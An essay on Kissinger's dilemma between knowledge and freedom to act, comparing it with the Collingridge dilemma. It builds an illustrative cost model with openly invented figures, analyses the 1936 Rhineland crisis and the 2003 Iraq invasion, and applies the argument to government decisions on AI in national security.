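# Kissinger's dilemma of knowledge and freedom to act, and government decisions on AI in national security

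## What Kissinger argued, and how it differs from the Collingridge dilemma

Kissinger's dilemma is the claim that a government is freest to act on a danger when it knows least about it, and that by the time it knows enough, the chance to act easily has often gone. Henry Kissinger (1923–2023), the American diplomat and historian, developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, after the appeasement of Nazi Germany and during the nuclear arms race. The name is not settled. Kissinger himself wrote of "the problem of conjecture in foreign policy", by which he meant that a leader has to act on an assessment that nobody can prove when the decision has to be made. Other writers have reached much the same idea independently, mostly by studying technology. The dilemma is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are deciding now which AI systems to buy, restrict, share or put into weapons,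 and they cannot yet show what those systems will do or what rival states mean to do with them.

Kissinger came to the United States as a refugee from Nazi Germany, returned in 1944 as an American soldier, and later taught history and government at Harvard for two decades. He became President Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and later served as secretary of state under Nixon and Gerald Ford. He wrote nearly all his work on conjecture before he held office. He did not think leaders learned much on the job. High office "consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it", he wrote in his memoirs, in a passage that appeared in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*. On that view, a leader facing a new danger relies mostly on convictions formed years earlier.

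### The texts

*A World Restored* (1957), Kissinger's doctoral dissertation in book form, is a study of how Metternich and Castlereagh, the Austrian and British foreign ministers, rebuilt the European order after Napoleon. Kissinger argued that the choice between their policies "did not reside in the 'facts,' but in their interpretation". He called this interpretation a moral act, because whether an estimate was valid depended on what the statesman wanted to achieve as well as on the evidence. More evidence alone would therefore not have settled the choice, since two ministers could read the same dispatches and reasonably favor different policies.

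Near the end of the book, Kissinger likened the statesman to a hero of classical drama who sees the future but can neither pass the vision on to his fellow citizens nor validate it. Nations learn by experience, so "they 'know' only when it is too late to act", and statesmen have to behave "as if their intuition were already experience". *The Prophet as Statesman*, Hardt's 1984 article comparing Kissinger's scholarship with his record in office, quotes the passage at length. The passage contains the basic dilemma but differs from the later versions in who lacks knowledge. In 1957 Kissinger described a statesman who has a vision of the future but struggles to get the nation to believe it. By 1963 he described a leader who does not know either.

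In a 1956 essay, "Reflections on American Diplomacy", Kissinger complained that American officials liked to put off commitments until they had all the facts, by which time a crisis had broken out or an opportunity had passed. The result was a policy "geared to dealing with emergencies" and poor at the long-term programmes that might have prevented them. Hardt picks out two weaknesses that Kissinger thought followed from this habit. Officials believed every Soviet change of heart until a new act of aggression disproved it, and they kept preparing for the last threat because they already had a response to it. Kissinger also blamed the way large organisations reward their staff. Success in foreign policy depends on "the correctness of an estimate which is in part conjectural", he wrote, but officials look for safety and routine, and their superiors judge them on mistakes avoided. This rewards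 officials who wait for proof, because they make very few visible mistakes.

Kissinger stated the problem most fully in two texts from 1963, which readers know mainly through quotations by his biographer, the historian Niall Ferguson. In a lecture that year, Kissinger said that policy in a new field requires an ability to "project beyond the known", with little to guide the policymaker "except what convictions he brings to it". He argued that every statesman must at some point choose between wanting certainty and relying on his own assessment, and that one who holds out for "demonstrable proof" becomes "a prisoner of events". His example was 1936, when the democracies could still have moved against Hitler but could not yet know what he was.

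The second text is an unpublished paper, "Decision Making in a Nuclear World". Kissinger described a leader choosing between two assessments, one that demands little effort and one that demands more. A leader who takes the easy assessment may turn out to be wrong, and then pays heavily. A leader who acts on a guess may spare himself a great deal of grief, but "will never be able to prove that his effort was necessary". Laid out as a grid, the choice has four outcomes:

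| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader acts early** | The harm never comes, and nobody can prove that it would have | The effort was wasted, and nobody can prove that either |
| **The leader waits** | The country pays a heavy price and knows why | The country pays nothing; the leader was lucky |

Unlike the outcomes in the bottom row, the two in the top row look the same from outside, because in both a government spent money, goodwill or lives and nothing happened afterwards. Early action therefore tends to destroy the evidence that would have justified it, and the surest way to find out whether a danger was real is to leave it alone. Kissinger attached no probabilities to the four cells and no sizes to the losses, so the grid describes a leader's position but is not enough to decide which row to choose.

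A neater wording of the argument, using the phrase "scope for action", also circulates. The closest version is in *Conception and conjecture in statecraft* (2024), a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It says that when the scope for creative action is greatest, the knowledge to act on is minimal or ambiguous. When there is enough knowledge to satisfy a cautious bureaucracy, "the capacity of the statesman to affect events is usually at a minimum". The commentary presents this as a paraphrase of Kissinger's view and does not name the source text. The 1968 essay "Central Issues of American Foreign Policy" does not contain it. "Domestic Structure and Foreign Policy", which opens Kissinger's 1969 collection *American foreign policy*, may be a likelier source, though that is a guess from its subject. Kissinger's memoirs use a similar phrase,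 "the scope for presidential decision", but in a complaint that cabinet departments try to narrow the president's choices, not in an argument about timing. Until the primary text is found, it is safest to treat the "scope for action" sentence as a paraphrase and rely on the 1963 passages for Kissinger's argument.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the texts yield an argument with four parts:

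1. A government's freedom to act on a danger shrinks as time passes.
2. Its relevant knowledge of the danger grows as time passes.
3. The period in which it is free to act and the period in which it knows enough barely overlap.
4. Nobody can prove that successful prevention was necessary, so prevention earns little credit.

The dilemma depends most on the third premise, which is also the easiest to overlook. Let K be the first date on which a government knows enough to act with confidence, and F the last date on which it can still act without unacceptable sacrifice. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that freedom to act shrinks and knowledge grows over time. K could still fall years before F, in which case the government could wait, learn, and then act, and would face no dilemma. Premise 3 rules this out by placing K after F, or so shortly before it that no real government could use the gap.

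Kissinger gave no general proof of this, but his main example suggests why it might hold for hostile states. Two camps can interpret an adversary's conduct in opposite ways for years, with neither learning more about its intentions until it attacks. K cannot come before F when only the harm itself can settle the question, but it can when smaller harms give warning of larger ones. Much of the disagreement over any particular case is about which kind of danger it is.

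K also depends on how much proof the government demands. A government that will act on a strong suspicion reaches K sooner than one that wants conclusive proof. Kissinger wanted leaders to act on fewer facts because he did not think they could make the facts arrive sooner. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) he called for "a willingness to run risks on partial knowledge", and he argued that demanding absolutes leads to inaction. This attitude dates back to his undergraduate thesis on Kant, in which he described freedom as something a person experiences in the act of choosing, whatever a later historian may say about inevitability. He saw deciding without knowing as the substance of statesmanship, rather than a defect that better staff work would cure.

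The first premise covers two different processes, which Kissinger conflates in his texts. In the first, outside events remove options, as when a rival rearms, allies commit themselves, or a crisis leaves hours instead of months to decide. In the second, the government removes its own options. According to The Strategist, Kissinger complained that departments do not bring a decision forward until a budget deadline, a visit or an open disagreement forces them to, and that committees reject the bolder proposals before ministers see them. A government can address the second process by reorganising how it makes decisions, but it can do much less about the first.

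On the fourth premise, Ferguson has been the most influential reader. His essay on four lessons from Kissinger, which appeared in part as History News Network's *Kissinger’s 4 lessons*, puts "the problem of conjecture, with its asymmetric payoffs" second on the list. The asymmetry is political. Critics can count what an early action cost, and nobody can count the calamity that did not happen. Kissinger had written that "posterity forgets how easily things might have been otherwise". Playing for time, meanwhile, does not always end badly, and it usually meets the least resistance at home. A leader who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to wait even when waiting is the worse policy for the country. (Ferguson calls the early action "preemptive". Strategists usually keep that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and call action against a threat that has not yet matured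 "preventive", which is what Kissinger had in mind.)

Kissinger made a related point about deterrence in *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy* in 1968. Deterrence, the policy of keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening unacceptable losses, is "tested negatively by things which do not happen", and it is "never possible to demonstrate why something has not occurred". The policy may have been excellent or barely good enough, or the opponent may never have meant to attack. Kissinger argued that the longer peace lasts, the more it strengthens the case of people who think defence was unnecessary in the first place. This extends the 1963 paper's point about a single decision going without credit to a policy that has to be kept up year after year and loses support because it works. The 1968 essay also urged the next administration to review, among other things, what missiles with several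 warheads would mean for security. Kissinger soon joined that administration and had to make such decisions himself.

Kissinger's argument has a serious gap. If a statesman "cannot validate" a vision, the four premises give no way to tell a sound conjecture from that of a fool or a fanatic. Kissinger answered that a knowledge of history and a clear conception of national goals improve a leader's guesses. Hardt doubts that this is enough, because one mind cannot follow complicated events across the world at once, and a leader who fits everything into a single framework will miss what is peculiar to each case. Hardt also thinks Kissinger overdrew the contrast between hesitant Americans and decisive Soviets, since Moscow had an enormous bureaucracy of its own. The Strategist sympathises with Kissinger more but concedes a good part of the objection, noting that not every brilliant maverick is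 correct, that some committees decide well, and that Churchill's bold Dardanelles campaign of 1915 failed.

I think the objection is best read as a limit on what the argument can do.

 Kissinger gave good reasons to distrust a demand for proof. Those reasons do not tell anyone whose unproved assessment to trust.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology*. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Emerging AI governance for international security*, quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". A new technology is easy to redirect while it is a prototype with a few users, but nobody yet knows how it will affect the people who come to depend on it. By the time the effects are visible,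 firms have built factories, workers have learned the skills, and other technologies have developed around it. For example, a city can easily decide how far to rely on the car before it builds its suburbs, but it learns what the suburbs are like only after building them.

Collingridge's dilemma shares the first three premises with Kissinger's, which is why people confuse the two. But Kissinger worried mostly about not knowing an adversary's intentions, while Collingridge worried about not knowing a technology's effects. Effects are easier to study. An engineer can test a machine on a small scale, and a country that bans a chemical can watch what happens in a neighboring country where it is legal. A government can't run a test like that on a rival's plans, because the rival may hide them, may not have settled them yet, and may change them in response to what the government does. Acting early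 against a state that meant no harm can also make it an enemy, and the government that acted will then take that state's hostility as proof that it was right.

The two dilemmas also differ in why the freedom to act is lost. In Kissinger's cases, an opponent grows stronger or time runs out in a crisis. In Collingridge's, a society limits its own choices through investment and habit, usually with no opponent involved. Warning signs are also more likely to appear gradually in Collingridge's cases. Harm to a few early users may reveal a technology's dangers before it harms millions, so decision-makers are more likely to learn enough while they can still act.

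The two men also drew different lessons. Kissinger wanted leaders to act on less evidence, which brings K forward. Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough for that, so he preferred to keep technologies easy to correct after they had spread, which pushes F back. A government can try both at once, but the first approach depends on its leaders' judgement, while the second depends on contracts, designs and laws that let it change course later.

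The two dilemmas overlap somewhat, even in Kissinger's own writing. In the 1968 essay, Kissinger noted that a scientific revolution was overturning weapons technology about every five years and that the gap between experts and decision-makers was widening. He wrote that survival could now seem to depend on the accident of a breakthrough. A leader in that position is unsure about the technology as well as the opponent.

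That is the usual position with AI in national security. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Their behaviour in the field is hard to predict, partly because designers want them to be unpredictable to the enemy, which can make them unpredictable to the designers too. This is the kind of ignorance Collingridge described. But a state may also put such weapons into service before testing them properly because it fears its rival is ahead, and that fear is a conjecture about the rival's intentions. Each kind of uncertainty increases the other. A government that trusts its rival less gives itself less time to find out what its own systems do.

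Trager makes the timing argument independently of Kissinger. He suggests that states may have a window for coordinated action, because stopping a capability from reaching new owners is likely to be easier than destroying it once they have it. He wants standing international bodies that regulate in anticipation instead of starting afresh with each invention. Stanley-Lockman is more pessimistic about how much of the window is left. She points out that conventional controls work when a few states hold the knowledge or when the inputs are scarce enough to monitor. For diffuse fields such as data science, she judges that the world has already reached Collingridge's later stage, where change is costly and slow. Both writers wrote before the present generation of AI systems, but Stanley-Lockman's condition is still a good first check on any proposed control, because it helps indicate how much freedom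 to act remains.

### The precautionary principle

Kissinger's argument resembles the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave harm. Kissinger too thought that waiting for certainty was a bad way to decide. The best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, applies it to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and limits it to cost-effective measures.

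The precautionary principle, though, is a rule for making the kind of choice that the dilemma describes. Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the rule. If the early measure is a preventive war, or a ban that would leave a country defenceless if its rival ignored it, both acting and waiting risk grave harm. A rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay does not settle which harm to risk. A regulator can also apply the principle to a food additive because it might be poisonous and the alternatives are cheap, without considering whether it will be harder to act later.

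The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to those of Kissinger and Collingridge, in which the choice is between acting on AI risks with little evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma does not settle which option to choose.

### Kissinger on artificial intelligence

Kissinger spent much of his last years on AI. He published "How the Enlightenment Ends" in The Atlantic in 2018, then co-wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher and the posthumous *Genesis* (2024) with Schmidt and Craig Mundie. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, Schmidt calls *Genesis* Kissinger's final project and describes AI as the second dangerous technology of his career, after nuclear weapons. According to Bove's *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (2023), Kissinger at 99 wanted to warn people about AI as he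 had once warned them about the bomb, but he called AI a "totally new problem".

The passages on strategy that reviewers and later writers have quoted from these works contain parts of the dilemma, but they do not set freedom to act against knowledge as the 1963 texts do. *Genesis* describes a "hinge point" in history and gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right, according to The Spectator's review. That is the first premise, that the time to act is running out, but it does not address what anyone would learn in the meantime. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* quotes a proposal that the major technological powers agree on ways of "maximizing decision time" when tension is high. This proposal concerns the minutes or hours of a crisis, when machines might outrun the people responsible for them, whereas Kissinger's earlier argument concerned the years before a crisis. He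 did use the word "dilemma" about AI, in a passage that the business school IMD quotes, but he meant that states will find it hard to restrain themselves together, or even to agree on what restraint is, when so many of them have the technology.

One theme in Kissinger's late work conflicts with his earlier argument. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a question from *The Age of AI* about software that applies a model no human recognises or understands: does it advance human knowledge, "Or is knowledge receding from us?" If knowledge is receding, the second premise fails. A government that waited would still lose its freedom to act, and might not gain the understanding it was waiting for. Kissinger does not seem to have connected this worry to the problem of conjecture, although it would have made the case against waiting much stronger than anything he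 wrote in 1963.

Later writers who cite Kissinger when discussing AI have mostly done so for reasons other than the problem of conjecture. Ferguson, who did more than anyone to revive the problem, does not mention it in the 2026 paper. He cites Kissinger there for proposing, in the last year of his life, that the United States and China negotiate limits on AI. Ferguson does think Xi Jinping could rationally conclude that the longer China waits to act, the more it risks an American cyberattack, which is the first premise applied to China. Allison (2024) quotes Kissinger on the rivalry between the two countries, and finds today's thinkers about the AI threat confused, but no more so than their predecessors at the start of the nuclear age. Global Security Review's *Kissinger Was Right* recommends his approach to statecraft to technologists and policymakers. The Strategist does apply the conjecture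 argument by name, to a possible war in the Indo-Pacific.

Kissinger made the argument about acting before the facts are known, and he was writing about hostile states and nuclear war. Its application to AI in security owes more to readers of Collingridge, such as Stanley-Lockman, and to writers such as Trager who worked it out from the technology.

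## Whether the argument favours acting early

Kissinger does not say how likely or how harmful each of his four outcomes would be, and a government needs estimates of both to choose between acting and waiting. The small model here uses invented figures for both, so its answers matter less than how much they change when one figure changes.

### A model of the choice

A government suspects a threat and can act now or wait. Five quantities describe its position:

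- p is the probability that the threat is real.
- A is the cost of acting now.
- K is the cost of acting later. (In the previous section K stood for a date. Here it is a cost.)
- L is the loss if nobody stops a real threat.
- q is the chance that action is still possible later.

Acting now costs A whatever the truth is, because the government pays before it knows. Assume for the moment that early action always works. Waiting reveals the truth. If the threat turns out to be false, the government pays nothing. If the threat is real, the government can still act with probability q and pays K, but with probability 1 − q it is too late and the country suffers L. On average, then, waiting costs

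p × [qK + (1 − q)L]

and acting now is cheaper whenever p is greater than A divided by the sum in brackets.

If A is 10, K is 30, L is 1,000 and q is 0.9, the sum in brackets is 27 + 100, or 127, and acting now is better once p exceeds 10/127, or about 0.08. The one-in-ten chance of being too late accounts for 100 of the 127, and the expected burden of acting late accounts for the other 27. If q is 0.5 instead, the sum is 15 + 500, or 515, and the threshold falls to about 0.02.

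If a government will certainly still be able to act later, the sum is only 30 and the threshold rises to a third. It will learn the truth while it can still act, so it can wait even with a fairly strong suspicion, although acting late will cost three times as much.

Kissinger's first two premises hold in all these cases, since acting becomes more expensive and knowledge increases over time. Yet a government that puts the probability of danger at 5% should wait if q is 0.9 and act if q is 0.5. The dilemma alone therefore doesn't determine when to act. That depends on how fast the chance to act is disappearing and how large the loss is compared with the cost of preventing it.

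Ignorance enters the model in two places, the first being the assumption that the government will learn something by waiting. If it learns nothing, it will face the same p later, but acting will involve a greater loss. The choice is then between acting now, with a loss of 10, and never acting, with an average loss of 1,000p, so the threshold drops to 0.01. Ignorance is therefore a reason to wait only if the government expects to know more later. If knowledge about AI is becoming harder to obtain, as Kissinger feared late in life, a government should act on weaker suspicions than the first calculation suggests.

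The second is the quality of the early action. A government that knows little may aim at the wrong thing. Suppose this happens 5% of the time and nobody can repair the mistake, so a real threat does its full damage. Acting now then costs 10 + (0.05 × 1,000p), or 10 + 50p. Setting this equal to 127p puts the threshold at 10/77, or about 0.13. If the government can instead correct a misdirected action later, on the same terms as if it had waited, the mistake adds 0.05 × 127p, or 6.35p, to the cost of acting now. The threshold is then 10/120.65, or about 0.083, which is almost the same as when early action never goes wrong.

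| Case (A = 10, K = 30, L = 1,000) | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Later action certain to be possible (q = 1) | 0.33 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.08 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.02 |
| q = 0.9, early action misdirected 5% of the time, no correction possible | 0.13 |
| q = 0.9, early action misdirected 5% of the time, correction possible | 0.083 |
| q = 0.9, waiting teaches nothing | 0.01 |

The difference between correctable and uncorrectable mistakes grows quickly as mistakes become more common. If early action goes wrong 12% of the time and nobody can correct it, waiting is better even when the threat is certain, because the expected loss is 130 from acting and 127 from waiting. If mistakes can be corrected, acting early is better at the same error rate once the probability of the threat exceeds about 0.09. A government that knows little can therefore justify acting early if it can change course. Otherwise,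 it needs either a low error rate or a very strong suspicion that the threat is real.

The low thresholds also depend on the measure being mild. If the burden of acting is ten times greater, so that A is 100 and K is 300, the threshold is 0.27 when q is 0.9. A government might respond to the same suspicion with a licensing rule or a preventive war, but the war needs far more evidence to justify it. The model leaves out the risk that acting makes an enemy of a harmless state, and a government that expects this should add the harm to A.

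### Option value

Economists worked out a more general version of the problem for decisions about dams and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that a developer can build on now or later but cannot restore. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Both found that when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected, the usual comparison of expected benefits is biased towards going ahead. The comparison omits what the OECD calls "quasi-option value", which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

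For example, a dam might be worth 10 if the government builds it this year and 8 if it builds next year. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, and the government will learn which from a survey by next year. The valley is worth 8 on average, so building now looks better if the government ignores the survey. If it waits for the survey, it can build the dam and get 8 if the valley is worthless, or keep the valley and get 16 if it is valuable. That averages 12, more than the 10 from building now. Waiting would be worth only 8 without the survey, and the 4 that the survey adds is the quasi-option value.

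In the dam's case, this argument favours delay because building the dam is the irreversible step. With pollution that permanently destroys an ecosystem, inaction is the irreversible step, so the same reasoning favours acting early. A government that restricts the pollution can lift the restriction if it later finds that nobody values the ecosystem, but one that waits cannot restore the ecosystem if it finds that people do. Acting and waiting are often both partly irreversible, as the OECD notes, because a policy may require equipment that has only one use. The two effects then favour opposite choices, and somebody has to estimate their sizes.

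In the model above, waiting keeps the government's money and acting early keeps its chance to act. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.9, the threat is false in 95 cases out of 100, and waiting saves the government 10 in each, an average of 9.5 across all 100 cases. In the other five, waiting costs 117 more than acting early, an average of 5.85 across all 100. The average saving is larger, so the government should wait. If q falls to 0.5, the average loss from waiting rises to about 25, and the government should act early.

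Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Kissinger's dilemma usually makes the same assumption, which is doubtful in foreign policy. A rival that hides its plans may reveal little to a government that only watches. A demand for inspections or a partial mobilisation forces the rival to respond, and the response is evidence. When a limited step produces knowledge that waiting would not, the case for postponing it is weaker than Arrow and Fisher's result suggests.

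### When nobody knows p

An obvious objection is that governments have no usable value for p. Nobody in 1936 could look up how often dictators with a grievance try to conquer a continent. Two well-informed ministers could have put the probability at 2% and 40%, and neither could have shown the other to be wrong. This is why Kissinger called the assessment a conjecture, and a formula that takes p as given seems to leave out the difficulty of estimating it.

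Analysts call this situation deep uncertainty, when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, what causes what, how likely the outcomes are, or how much they matter. The best-known method for handling it is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, the American research institute. The analyst tests each policy against a very large number of possible futures, finds the conditions in which it fails badly, and looks for a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one.

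Applied to the small model, this turns the question round. The government starts from the threshold and asks whether any reasonable estimate of p falls on the other side of it. If q lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold lies between 0.02 and 0.08. Ministers who disagree about whether the danger is 10% or 60% can then stop arguing, because both figures favour acting. Ministers whose estimates run from 1% to 30% cannot, and they would do better to look for a cheaper or more easily corrected measure than to refine p. (Being unsure of p doesn't in itself favour either side. A government that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.25 should, if it wants the lowest average cost, behave as if p were 0.13.)

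A rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 needs no probabilities. A government works out the most it could regret each choice, then picks the choice with the smaller figure. In the model's first version, a government that acts needlessly regrets spending 10, while one that waits too long regrets losing 990 more than it had to, so the rule favours acting. But it also favours acting against any threat, however far-fetched, if somebody can imagine a large enough loss. And if early action can go wrong beyond repair, the two figures become 980 and 990, which are too close to be a useful guide. The rule is weakest when acting and waiting can both end in disaster, and war is the clearest example.

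The reply answers part of the objection, because a government can often decide without an exact probability. But it still has to judge which futures to consider and how much harm its own action would do. Leaders got those judgements badly wrong over Iraq in 2003, and historians still argue about whether they did so over the Rhineland in 1936.

### The Rhineland, March 1936

Kissinger's own example was the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to German troops. Germany had accepted this ban again, this time freely, in the Locarno Pact of 1925. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in about 30,000 men, according to German History in Documents and Images, but only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. He blamed the new treaty between France and the Soviet Union and, in the same speech, offered to negotiate new agreements for the peace of Europe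 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1955).

The British government had few illusions about Hitler's promises. In a memorandum written the next day and reprinted in the document collection *British-French appeasement*, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, warned that Britain must expect Hitler to repudiate "any treaty even if freely negotiated" once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough. He drew what now looks like a strange conclusion from this, that Britain should seek as lasting a settlement as it could get while Hitler was in the mood for one, and that it "must discourage any military action by France".

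Eden's two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the question of whether Hitler broke treaties from the question of whether he meant to rule Europe. The answer to the first was plain by 1936. The second was still unclear, although some people had warned of it early. Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, told London in April 1933 that Hitler intended to carry out what he had written in *Mein Kampf*. RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026) describes the choice as one between two readings of Germany: a dissatisfied power that would settle down once its limited demands were met, or a revolutionary one. The march into the Rhineland fitted either reading, since German soldiers were entering German territory. Many in Britain also thought the Treaty of Versailles unjust.

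Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 settled the matter, because he could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. RealClearHistory regards that month as the real turning point, since the case for appeasement was arguable only until then. Britain and France gave Poland a guarantee soon after, and were at war by September. On this account, the decisive evidence came less than six months before the war, long after easier measures had stopped being possible. This fits Kissinger's third premise, that the time when governments know enough barely overlaps with the time when they are free to act.

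It is harder to say whether a small effort early on would ever have been enough. The evidence that it would have been comes mostly from the German side. According to EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland*, the troops had orders to retire at once if the French advanced. Hitler later said that Germany would then have had to withdraw "with our tails between our legs". German History in Documents and Images also says that French troops could have stopped the move quickly, and that the French government overestimated the German force.

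*Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005), a study for the US Army War College, explains why France did not try. After the losses of 1914–18, the French general staff had built an army to defend a fortified frontier. Its peacetime units needed reservists from a general mobilisation to reach full strength, and it had no standing force that could strike at short notice. General Gamelin, the army's chief, admitted after the crisis that sending even a symbolic expedition into the Rhineland was "unrealistic". French governments also believed that they could not fight Germany without Britain. The foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures", according to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016), but Eden noted with relief in his memorandum that Flandin had also said France would not act alone.

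In the model, a government knows what acting will involve. In 1936, estimates of this may have differed more than estimates of Hitler's intentions. French leaders thought acting meant mobilising for a general war. The German orders suggest it might have meant a crisis lasting a few days. France could have found out by advancing, but its army was organised in a way that made a small advance hard to attempt.

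Historians also dispute what a German retreat would have achieved. Some German officers said later that it would have brought Hitler down. The historian Ernest May found no evidence that the generals were ready to turn on him then, and thought they differed with him only over timing. Record considers Hitler undeterrable and concludes that war was coming as long as he held power. According to the political scientist Scott Silverstone, British ministers feared that victory would inflame the German desire for revenge and bring on the larger war they were trying to avoid.

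These are all reasons to expect early action to go wrong, so it matters whether France could have corrected a mistake. An advance that only sent the German battalions home would have left Hitler in power, but France would have kept its buffer zone and its reputation and could have acted again. An invasion to overthrow the regime would have been much harder to undo. The British fear is therefore a strong argument against the invasion but a weaker one against the limited advance.

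The harm done by waiting is clearer. Parker (2011), in *The First Capitulation*, notes that remilitarising the Rhineland let Germany gather an attacking army about a hundred miles further west. Record judges that the greatest damage was to French prestige. Belgium moved towards neutrality, Mussolini drew closer to Hitler, and France's allies in eastern Europe lost confidence that it would ever attack on their behalf. By March 1938 the British chiefs of staff were advising that no military pressure could stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia, the western half of Czechoslovakia.

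In an influential account, *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood all this and waited on purpose. On this account, they saw the Nazi threat clearly and did not expect appeasement to prevent a war. They believed that the military balance had already tipped towards Germany by 1936, and that British rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade. If so, they rejected Kissinger's first premise, because they expected action to become easier. If we swap the model's two costs, making them 30 for acting early and 10 for acting late, the threshold at q = 0.9 rises from 0.08 to about 0.28. At q = 0.98, waiting is better even when the threat is certain.

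Record disagrees about the motive and thinks misjudgement of Hitler was perhaps the main source of the policy. His figures also suggest that the delay helped Britain less than it seemed to, because Germany used the time too. In September 1938 Germany had 37 divisions in the field against 35 Czechoslovak ones with strong fortifications. Six months later it took over Czechoslovakia without a battle, gaining a 15% increase in arms production and enough weapons to equip 20 new divisions.

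The Rhineland crisis is good evidence that freedom to act can shrink quickly and that knowledge can come late. It is weaker evidence that the democracies missed an easy victory, which would have required a German retreat with lasting effects and a kind of army that France did not have. If Ripsman and Levy are right, it is also an odd example of the problem of conjecture, because British leaders guessed Hitler's intentions fairly well and their mistake, if they made one, was about the military balance.

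### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove what they said was a growing danger, and the argument for not waiting for better evidence was close to Kissinger's. President Bush had said in January 2002, "I will not wait on events while dangers gather." When an interviewer raised the question of evidence that August, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, answered that countries had raised the same question about Hitler, and that millions had died because of the miscalculation (Record quotes both men). In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped him.

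Kissinger supported the Iraq war. In a Washington Post article in August 2002, he argued that the spread of weapons of mass destruction, Saddam Hussein's record of hostility and his refusal to accept workable inspections together justified pre-emptive action.

The assessment was false. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and reported in the autumn of 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only small numbers of old chemical shells. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. The group found no written plan to rebuild the weapons, but it concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to do so once sanctions ended, and that he had let the world stay unsure partly to deter Iran.

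In the terms of the model, p was much lower than the administration believed. The administration also underestimated A, which may have been the worse error. It expected a short war, but the occupation lasted more than eight years, and about 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. An error that large in A can lead a government to the wrong decision even if its estimate of the threat is sound.

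The case for acting at once also depended on q being low, and there was little sign that it was. Richard Perle, who chaired an advisory board at the Pentagon, argued that the danger would only grow as Saddam expanded his arsenal. But UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and were supplying the missing knowledge. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they needed months, not years, to complete the key tasks. By then, in Record's words, "12 years of war and sanctions" had broken the Iraqi threat. The United States could have invaded as easily, or nearly as easily, a year later. Suppose that war cost 100 in 2003 and would have cost 120 after further inspections, and that there was a 98% chance it would still be possible then. Waiting then costs about 138 if the threat is real, and war is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.73. Those figures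 are made up as well, but a government would have to change them a great deal to justify war on a suspicion.

Iraq also shows that Kissinger was partly wrong to claim that a leader who acts early can never learn whether the effort was necessary. Bush did learn, because the invasion allowed the Iraq Survey Group to search the country and establish what weapons Saddam had. Early action can uncover evidence about what a rival had, even though it destroys evidence about what the rival would have done. Nobody can now establish what Saddam would have done in 2010 if sanctions had been lifted. Some defenders of the war have since shifted to that question, where Kissinger's point still holds.

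Kissinger's support for the invasion of Iraq also bears on his claim that knowing history improves a leader's guesses. In 2002 few people knew more history than he did, yet he endorsed a war that rested on a false assessment of Iraq's weapons. This suggests that knowledge of history is a poor substitute for weapons inspections, though one case proves little, and intelligence services in several countries made the same mistake.

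### The Munich analogy and the politics of acting early

Several people in the Iraq debate reasoned from the same historical example as Kissinger. Record traces this habit through half a century of American decisions. Truman compared the communists in Korea with Hitler. Eisenhower used the 1930s to argue for joint action with Britain in Indochina, and Kennedy cited them in the Cuban missile crisis. Lyndon Johnson said that leaving Vietnam would have been "exactly what Chamberlain did". Reagan, both Bushes and Clinton made similar comparisons. The comparison is named after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, but people who use it are often also thinking of the Rhineland.

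Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), the fullest study of how such comparisons work, examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to South Vietnam. Khong argues that officials used analogies to reason, not only to persuade the public afterwards. They used them to judge what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake, how likely each option was to succeed and whether it was right. He finds that Korea influenced their choice of measures more than Munich did, while Munich shaped their sense of the stakes. They tended to pick analogies by surface resemblance and to keep them despite contrary evidence.

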